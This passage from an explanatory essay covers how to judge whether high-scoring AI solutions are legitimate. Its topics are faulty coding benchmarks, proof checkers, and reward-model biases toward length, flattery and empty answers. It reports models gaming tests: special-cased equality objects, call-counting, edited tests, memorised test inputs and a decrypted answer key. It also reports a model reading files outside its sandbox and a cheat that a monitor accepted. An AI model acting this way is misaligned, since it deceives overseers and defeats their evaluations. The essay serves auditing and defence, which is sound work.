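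Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Differences between scores from different versions of the benchmark don't measure progress. The score also covers style and conventions, so the remaining 50.9% doesn't measure how often the code malfunctions.

### When the test is wrong

Some apparent near misses are correct answers that faulty tests reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

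In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, the name used in the project's own fix, so a patch that solved the problem with a different function name failed.

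Another 18.8%, including the SymPy problem, tested features that the description left out. The original SymPy fix dealt with three faults in the function, but the description given to models covers only the missing zero. Models often repaired that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Such a patch satisfies the description but is incomplete by the project's standard, and the description alone doesn't show which standard applies.

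The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 often failed. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures, though probably not all, because some models pass flawed tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

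METR found wrong rejections much less often than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also counted only patches that maintainers would merge, while OpenAI counted any correct solution.

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. A score can therefore be too low because correct answers fail, or too high because near misses pass.

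A rejected program is a real near miss if it gives a wrong result on an input that the description covers. For the function that returns the last k items, k = 0 is such an input. No such input exists for a patch that fails only because it lacks a function called `get_annotation`. If adding the expected name makes the patch pass, the fault was in the test.

### Repairing near misses with a checker

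A near miss needs only a small correction, so a checker that shows where the error is can save most of the work. Suppose each step of a 100-step proof has a 99% chance of being right. If the checker reports only that the proof is wrong, the model has to rewrite all of it each time, and needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or 273 steps. If the checker identifies the wrong steps and the model rewrites only those, the average is 101 steps. This assumes that a rewritten step also has a 99% chance of being right, but the chance will be lower if the model doesn't know how to do that step.

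Lean gives feedback of this kind. For the incomplete proof about n³ − n, it would list n = 3k + 2 as a case still to prove. For the misapplied theorem about maximums, it would require a proof that the interval includes its endpoints, which (0, 1) does not. A compiler likewise reports misspelled names, but it would accept the faulty `last` function, which breaks no rule of the language. Exposing that fault would require a test with k = 0.

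Maestro, which revises its plans in response to Lean's feedback, proved 14 more of the 100 FATE-X problems than a plain agent using the same model. The plain agent also wrote its proofs in Lean, so the gain shows how much better use of feedback helps, rather than whether feedback helps at all.

Writing for an exact checker is also a separate skill. Dekoninck and colleagues' ArXivLean tests whether models can prove recent research results in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 47.2%, even though a human reviewer had kept only statements whose proofs seemed practical to write in Lean. Without that selection, models scored close to zero. Lean also can't check whether a formal proof covers everything in the written solution. *Magenta* (2026) adds a final judge to compare the two, and rejects the solution if an argument in the written version is missing from the Lean version.

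Criticism can help even without an exact checker. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* compares its system, which lets a model work on a problem in repeated rounds, with each model's standard coding agent on the 2026 IMO. With the report's system, GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 2.0, although the models received no grades while they worked. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of revision from the effects of other differences between the systems. None of the 18 runs with models weaker than Claude Fable 5 solved Problem 3.

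An inexact checker limits what repair can achieve because the model revisits only the errors that the checker catches. In the 100-step proof, a checker that misses 30% of wrong steps raises the chance of a fully correct proof from 37% to 74%. Further rounds with the same checker add nothing unless it misses different errors each time.

In early 2025, language models were very poor at checking olympiad proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme and a correct solution, and two still consistently gave far too many points. Human graders gave QwQ's proofs 1.2 out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 23.8. The third model, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI's models.

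Checkers are now much better, but different models can still share a weakness. At the end of the 2026 contest, Nemotron's internal judges estimated its total at roughly 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that Moshkov and colleagues used afterwards. The official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders gave one point each. The error was small, but comparing the two estimates could not reveal it because they were about the same. Moshkov and colleagues continued the search for several more hours and found a better proof of Problem 6, which human mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7, but no improvement on Problem 3.

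Feedback from a faulty test can make a correct program worse. A model that sees the import error from the `get_annotation` test can pass the test by adding a function with that name, whether or not the program needs one. If the model changes a correct calculation to match a wrong expected output, the program passes the test but is now slightly wrong.

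## How to judge whether a narrow high-scoring solution is legitimate

A program that passes every test can be correct, a near miss or an exploit, and a one-character edit may break it in any of these cases. A reviewer can start to judge which it is by finding out how often passing programs of that kind are correct, and then run checks that correct and wrong programs pass at different rates.

### How often a passing program is correct

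Before language models, many automatic repair systems generated thousands of small patches for a faulty program and kept those that passed its tests. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two such systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs in eight large open-source programs. They tried 16 search spaces, each allowing a different range of patches. For 45 of the bugs, no search space contained a correct patch. The other bugs mostly had one correct patch, and none had more than four in any search space. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as numerous as correct ones.

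The exception was the interpreter for the language PHP, which came with 8,471 tests, while none of the other programs had more than 773. At its standard setting, SPR found 197 passing patches for PHP, of which 15 were correct, or about 12 wrong patches for each correct one. For the other programs it found 2,558 passing patches, of which only eight were correct, or about 319 wrong ones for each. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's stronger tests. Both ratios make SPR look better than it was, because they cover only the 24 bugs that had a correct patch to find.

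A wider search often produced worse results. Prophet's first passing patch was correct for ten PHP bugs at the standard setting but for only four at the widest. For five of the others, the widest search found no passing patch within its 12-hour limit.

Language models' patches that pass the tests are much more likely to be correct, probably because the models use the bug report and their knowledge of programming as well as the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three AI tools that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. 7.8% of the patches failed when they ran all of each project's own tests, instead of only the test files changed by the original fix. They also generated tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behaviour can be acceptable,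 but 28.6% of the 77 such patches they inspected by hand were certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong, or about one for every eight correct ones. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about 20% of passing patches, which implies about one wrong patch for every four correct ones.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the mathematics library. When a user turned off automatic evaluation, SymPy rejected ordinary points with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The AI patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

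The right starting odds that a candidate is legitimate depend on how it was produced. Wang and colleagues' odds are probably about right for a single patch that a strong model wrote from a bug report. If a system tried thousands of variants until one passed, Long and Rinard's figures are the safer guide.

### An audit in five steps

1. Write down what the solution should do, without mentioning the score. For a sorting function, this is "return the same numbers in increasing order", not "pass the ten tests". Comparing this description with the tests reveals what they leave out. Tests that check only the order, for example, leave out "the same numbers", which is why a program that returns an empty list gets full marks. This step can't reveal whether a particular program exploits the gap, and the description may itself be wrong.

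2. Keep the solution fixed and score it with fresh tests or an independent checker. If the optimiser can revise the program after seeing the results, the fresh tests become part of the score it is optimising. Fresh tests reveal whether the solution depends on the old ones, but not whether a failure comes from cheating or from an honest mistake.

3. Vary details that shouldn't matter, such as file names, the order of the tests and the machine. This lowers the score of a brittle exploit but not that of a correct proof. It can't reveal an exploit that depends on something nobody thought to vary.

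4. Ask why the solution works, and test the explanation on something new. Fung's proof predicts that after the third pass of his sorting function, the first three numbers are in order and the third is the largest in the list. Anyone can confirm this by printing the list. A false explanation will often fail such a test. But a correct solution may not have an explanation yet, and a model can give a plausible one for a cheat.

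5. Look for access to the evaluator itself, by checking which files the system opened, whether it edited the tests and what it fetched from the internet. A clean log can't rule out access that the log doesn't record.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) applied the second step to 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The AI agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test would do both in the same query. Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests. Instead of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The difference between the visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program,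 and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, which is too broad, because an honest programmer can get two features right and make a mistake in how they interact. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also says that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking. Its monitor instead checks the code for values copied from the visible tests. The distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to use the program, which is wrong either way, but it does matter when deciding whether to repair the program or the evaluator.

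The fifth step is necessary because a correct answer can still come from cheating. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model identified which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Marking those answers again would only confirm that they are right. Someone who just wants the answers may not mind how the model got them, but the answers are not evidence that it can solve questions that have no key. Isolating the system helps, but it can fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in external testing, the model used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it.

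### How much a fresh test suite proves

Suppose the starting odds are 1 correct patch to 300 wrong ones, as in Long and Rinard's harder cases. Each fresh test suite passes 99% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. Passing one suite therefore multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.99/0.05 = 19.8. After a patch passes k suites, the probability that it is correct is

0.99^k / (0.99^k + 300 × 0.05^k)

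This assumes that the suites miss errors independently. If they all miss the same errors, some wrong patches pass every suite. The last column of the table assumes that 6 of the 300 wrong patches pass every suite and the other 294 pass each one independently about 3% of the time, so a single suite still passes 5% of the wrong patches overall.

| Fresh suites passed | Probability correct, independent suites | Probability correct, shared blind spot |
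|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 57% | 14% |
| 3 | 96% | 14% |

If the suites are independent, passing three of them is fairly convincing evidence that a patch is correct. But with the shared blind spot, a third suite, or even a tenth, adds almost nothing, because by then nearly all the surviving wrong patches are the six that no suite can catch. Measuring each suite's error rate separately doesn't reveal the problem, since the two cases look identical after one suite.

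Real test suites can share blind spots. Yu and colleagues compared their stronger tests with those of UTBoost, an earlier project that had also added tests to SWE-bench Verified. Their tests rejected 2,184 of the passing patches and UTBoost's rejected only 105, so UTBoost's tests passed at least 95% of the patches that the later tests rejected. If those patches are wrong, passing UTBoost's tests multiplies the odds of correctness by about 1.05 at most, not 19.8.

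Yu and colleagues got further by having a language model write incorrect patches that passed every existing test, then adding tests to reject them. An auditor can do the same on a small scale with a few planted errors. It also helps if someone who hasn't seen the old tests writes the new ones from the description in step 1. If a rule can check any output, as with sorting, the auditor can try a million random inputs.

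A failed test is not conclusive either, since tests can reject correct code. In the first draft of Yu and colleagues' tests, the tests for 53 of the 500 problems required details of the developers' own fix. Suppose a patch has an 80% chance of being correct before it fails a suite that passes 5% of wrong patches. That chance falls to 4% if the suite rejects 1% of correct patches, but only to 30% if it rejects 10% of them. In the second case, somebody should read the failing test before discarding the patch.

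### Tests that no honest program can pass

Most benchmarks can't show directly how often a model exploits the tests, because a passing program may be a legitimate solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task description. Its "one-off" version changes one expected value, so that a test might require f(2) to be 5 when the description implies 4. Its "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one. Models are instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model that passes has violated its instructions.

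There are 349 of these tasks based on SWE-bench Verified and 103 based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the original correct fix failed the altered tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Some models edited the tests, while others found ways to pass them unchanged. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 defined a new kind of object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how many times a test had called its function and returned a different answer the second time.

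Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions and working conditions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help lowered its pass rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways.

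Zhong and colleagues also had two Claude models check the records of these runs for cheating. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, the task was to replace outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and described it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted that explanation. A clean report from such a monitor is therefore modest evidence that a solution is legitimate. If 10% of programs are cheats and the monitor catches half of them, about 5% of the programs it clears are still cheats.

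These rates apply when honest success is impossible, and a model may cheat much less on ordinary tasks. They also vary widely between models and set-ups. *ALEval* ran the 103 conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks on six newer models, allowing up to five attempts at each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.2%, GPT-5.4 80.6% and GLM 5.1 75.7%, while the other three passed under 5%. Gemini and GPT-5.4 admitted to reward hacking every time they were asked afterwards, which *ALEval* takes as a sign of confusion about the task rather than deception. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 3.9%, but it cheated 45.0% of the time on a different set of impossible coding problems, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor should not assume that a model with a low rate on one such test will behave well on another.

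### What a proof checker guarantees

For a formal proof, one exact check can replace this accumulation of evidence. Lean checks every step of a finished proof with a relatively small program called the kernel. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects any proof with an invalid step, so an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable. It then doesn't matter how the optimiser found the proof or how easily a small edit would break it.

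The formal statement may still differ from the intended one. If the theorem is only that a function's output is in increasing order, Lean will accept a proof of it for a program that always returns an empty list. One precaution is to fix the statement in advance. A discussion on Lean Zulip (2026) includes an example challenge file that states Fermat's Last Theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. A submission then has to prove exactly that statement. The auditor still has to read the definitions used in the statement, and can test them on small cases with known answers.

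A proof can also rely on an axiom that its author added, perhaps one that assumes the conclusion. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. The list also shows whether the proof depends on a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The third risk is a fault in the checker. Lean fixed two within a week in July 2026. Both let a specially written program get a false theorem past the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), it did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Ramana Kumar found the second, and Lean acknowledged when releasing the fix that it did affect comparator.

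Kumar used the second fault to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add 1 when it's odd. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have Lean's fault, but it had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. People have found faults of this kind in Isabelle and many other proof checkers too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

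Two checkers with separate code protect well against accidental errors, because one will probably catch a mistake the other misses, but they protect less well against a proof designed to fool both. An optimiser rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof would earn full reward for exploiting a fault in Lean, so the safest course is to recheck its proofs outside the system that produced them, using up-to-date versions of several checkers.

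### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A genuine solution can be extremely narrow, as mathematicians saw in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together have different images. The conjecture stated that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, no two points anywhere have the same image, and another polynomial map can reverse the first.

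Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample for three numbers that came from work with Claude Fable. Terence Tao gives it in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Writing u for 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to

(u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the points by hand in a few minutes and the determinant in a little longer.

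Changing one coefficient can ruin the example. If the 3 in the last component becomes a 2, the determinant at points with y = 0 is −2 + 3x²z, which is no longer constant. But doubling the whole first component does no harm, because the determinant becomes −4, which is still constant, and the three points still share an image. How narrow the solution is depends on which edits count as small, as it does with programs.

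Such a map was also very hard to find by chance. A general map of this degree could have a determinant of degree 18, and all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients would have to be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic error.) A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three components. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

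The counterexample holds up well under the audit. The property we want doesn't involve a score, and access to an evaluator couldn't make incorrect arithmetic correct. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in Isabelle, independently of the Lean versions that appeared the same day. They also verified that the entries in their formal Jacobian were correct, which guards against a misstated theorem.

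There is now an explanation of why the counterexample works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic, so three points can share an image. Tao adds a condition that keeps the root of the linear polynomial away from the roots of the quadratic, so that a small change can't turn one choice into another. According to this explanation, a map built this way should have a constant determinant. Tao built one, calculated a determinant of −1, and found that it was the original map up to simple changes of variable. Tao still has no satisfying geometric explanation for one step, but the counterexample's validity doesn't depend on it.

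A judge that relied on its prior beliefs could have rejected this solution. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open. Substituting the three points into the formula would have been a better test than relying on a model's memory.

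### Why narrowness alone is weak evidence

Finding that a candidate is fragile changes the odds that it is correct only if correct solutions and exploits differ in how often they are fragile. Suppose a random edit breaks 95% of correct proofs and 98% of fake ones. Seeing a proof break then multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. This is a much smaller change than in the earlier calculation, where passing the independent test suite multiplied the odds by 19.8.

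For a tile recipe, fragility could be much more informative. If normal variation in the kiln ruins 10% of good recipes and 80% of those that exploit a flaw in the test, a failure divides the odds that a recipe is good by eight. Adding noise to known correct solutions and known exploits can show whether fragility separates them, and the same check can be used on honest and hacked models.

The narrowness of the whole target does matter, because it affects the starting odds that a candidate is correct. On the machine with five settings, a slightly faulty test passed about 300 wrong solutions for every correct one. With a sixth setting of the same tolerance, it would pass about 16,000. A smaller target therefore needs a test that passes fewer wrong candidates, but this applies equally to every candidate that passes, fragile or not. The Jacobian counterexample was a tiny target, but exact arithmetic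 passes no wrong candidates, so the poor odds of finding it by chance are no reason to doubt it.

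## Finding broad exploits: length, flattery and answers that fool many judges

A broad exploit keeps its score under many changes of wording, prompt or evaluator. A padded wrong answer can be one, whereas a program that reads its answers from a file fails as soon as someone renames the file. The theory that exploits sit on sharp peaks doesn't fit broad exploits, and averaging doesn't remove them.

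### Why averaging leaves a steady bias in place

Suppose a judge scores answers by

score = quality + b × length

Smoothing changes the length of each copy by a random amount δ. If δ is zero on average, the average contribution of length is

b × average of (length + δ) = b × length

which is what it was before, whatever the noise scale.

For example, a judge might add half a point per 100 words to an answer's quality score. A correct 200-word answer with a quality of 5 then scores 6, and a wrong 600-word answer with a quality of 4 scores 7. Randomly adding or removing 50 words doesn't change either average. Smoothing can also widen the gap, as it did between the sorting function and the empty list. If random edits lower the quality of half the copies of the correct answer to 4, its smoothed score drops to 5.5, while the wrong answer's stays at 7.

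Averaging over judges also doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose each judge also makes an independent random error on each answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging k judges reduces the standard deviation of that error to 1/√k, but the average still includes the full b × length because every judge adds it.

| Number of judges | Random error in the average | Points the wrong answer gains from its extra length | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
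|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2 | 99.8% |

When judges share a bias towards the wrong answer, sixteen of them pick it more reliably than one does, because averaging removes the random errors that sometimes favoured the correct answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a model is trained on the average of n reward models with no shared bias, its true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. If the reward models do share a bias, training converges on whatever the biased average favours.

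### Length

Training language models on human feedback, through a reward model, made their answers longer, which researchers had mostly dismissed as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained models with 7 billion weights on three sets of preferences, and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained once they matched length. The share was 27% for a set of conversations and 53% for technical questions.

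Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained normally. Language models judged these comparisons and may be biased towards longer answers. But the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were even longer. Training for length, with a penalty for moving far from the original model, must therefore have changed something besides length.

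Developers have since trained reward models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and some of these models are now biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic. Each question came with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a padded version of the correct one (477). The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones penalised it, which made them more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct but wordy one. All five had a statistically significant bias in one direction or the other.

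For a judge that chooses between two answers, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple measure of length bias:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 25 points. Its overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. The same work studied a related preference for answers that contain more information. Judges of answers about images were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but barely better than chance when it was wrong in half.

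Correcting a reward model for length can leave it with a length bias among answers to the same question, which are the answers an optimiser chooses between. One published method estimates how reward rises with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts the trend. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested this method on five reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within questions, the corrected rewards of the four newest models favoured shorter answers on general instructions and longer ones on arithmetic, in most cases more strongly than before.

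Fein and colleagues had more success by finding the direction in which a reward model's internal numbers differ between padded and short correct answers, and removing that component. The average within-question correlation on general instructions fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, this also improved the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the chosen answers would win if length made no difference. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to arithmetic questions, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

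A plain penalty on length can do harm. Lamparth and colleagues used one to train a model with 3 billion weights, and its answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither changed in training without the penalty. They attribute this to the optimiser moving from one biased feature, length, to another, confidence, since hedging takes words and reward models tend to dislike it. Fein and colleagues did find that opening a correct answer with an expression of doubt lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The rise in confidence is small, though, and shortening the answers may have lowered accuracy in other ways too.

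### Flattery

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

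OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs-up reward because both depend on whether people like an answer, so they share the same b in the example's notation.

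Measurements of sycophancy vary with what researchers count. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists earlier results, including findings that models dropped their own answer for the user's 58.2% of the time and, in another measurement, agreed with users' false claims 63.7% of the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, so a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour them.

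Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. Take a question in which the user states a false belief. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees earns a reward of r₁ and every answer that corrects the user earns r₀. Training with strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(β(r₁ − r₀))

A model that agreed 30% of the time before training agrees 54% of the time afterwards when β(r₁ − r₀) is 1, and 76% when it is 2. If corrections receive higher rewards than agreement, the same training reduces agreement.

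To find out which case is common, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers produced more sycophancy as N grew, and on the others it produced less.

People who rate answers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the questioner's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings do come from the people who asked the questions.

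### Answers with nothing in them

Some broad exploits are very short. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found them when a training run collapsed. The judge was a language model that compared each response with a reference answer. The model in training had learned to submit only a stock phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge kept accepting it. Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on five sets of questions, using ten empty responses that a sound judge would always reject, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space.

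| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained judge, 7 billion weights | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge on 160,000 ordinary examples of marked answers and 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, with every opening sentence labelled as wrong. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human markers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The original general-purpose model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, and a version trained only on the ordinary examples accepted 1.1%. Adding the opening sentences mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to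 2.9%.

Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five was an unreliable defence. It lowered the acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, worked much better on arithmetic, where the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the test takes minutes to repeat on a new one.

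### Several reward models instead of one

Repeated votes from one judge tend to share its bias, but separately trained reward models might not. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same human preferences. They used each group's average score to pick the best of several candidate summaries, then compared the chosen summaries with the original model's. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The figure was 87.3% for a group whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and 90% for a group whose members differed from the start.

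The groups did not remove biases that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a group's average as the reward in training, the share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

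Using models from different developers did not solve the problem either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on arithmetic without access to the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would call the answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with assurances that no other conclusion was logical. Averaging the rewards from four evaluators, each built on a different model, made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

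A small amount of reliable evidence helped far more. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw the correct answer for 10% of the questions, and fell slightly when it saw only 1%. The logarithm may be part of the reason. Suppose an exploit raises the probability of a "yes" from 95% to 99% on ordinary questions, which adds about 0.04 to the score each time. If the evaluator sees the correct answer on one question in a hundred and the probability there drops to 0.01%, that question lowers the total score by 9.2, or 0.092 per question on average, which outweighs the gain.

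### Some length and agreement is deserved

A longer answer may contain more useful information, and a model should agree with a user who is right. Removing all influence of length or agreement from the score can therefore make it a worse measure of quality. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT preferences so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing.

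Agreement is even harder to separate from quality. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could answer unaided and added a suggestion from the user. One model followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58.3% of the time. Even the most resistant of the five models followed 24% of wrong suggestions. Removing an internal direction had worked for length, but it could not reduce harmful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other damage. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* likewise traces side effects to qualities the company wanted, such as being supportive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that an excited tone, one of the components of sycophancy it measures, was associated with greater trust in the model, so users' approval can't separate warmth from flattery.

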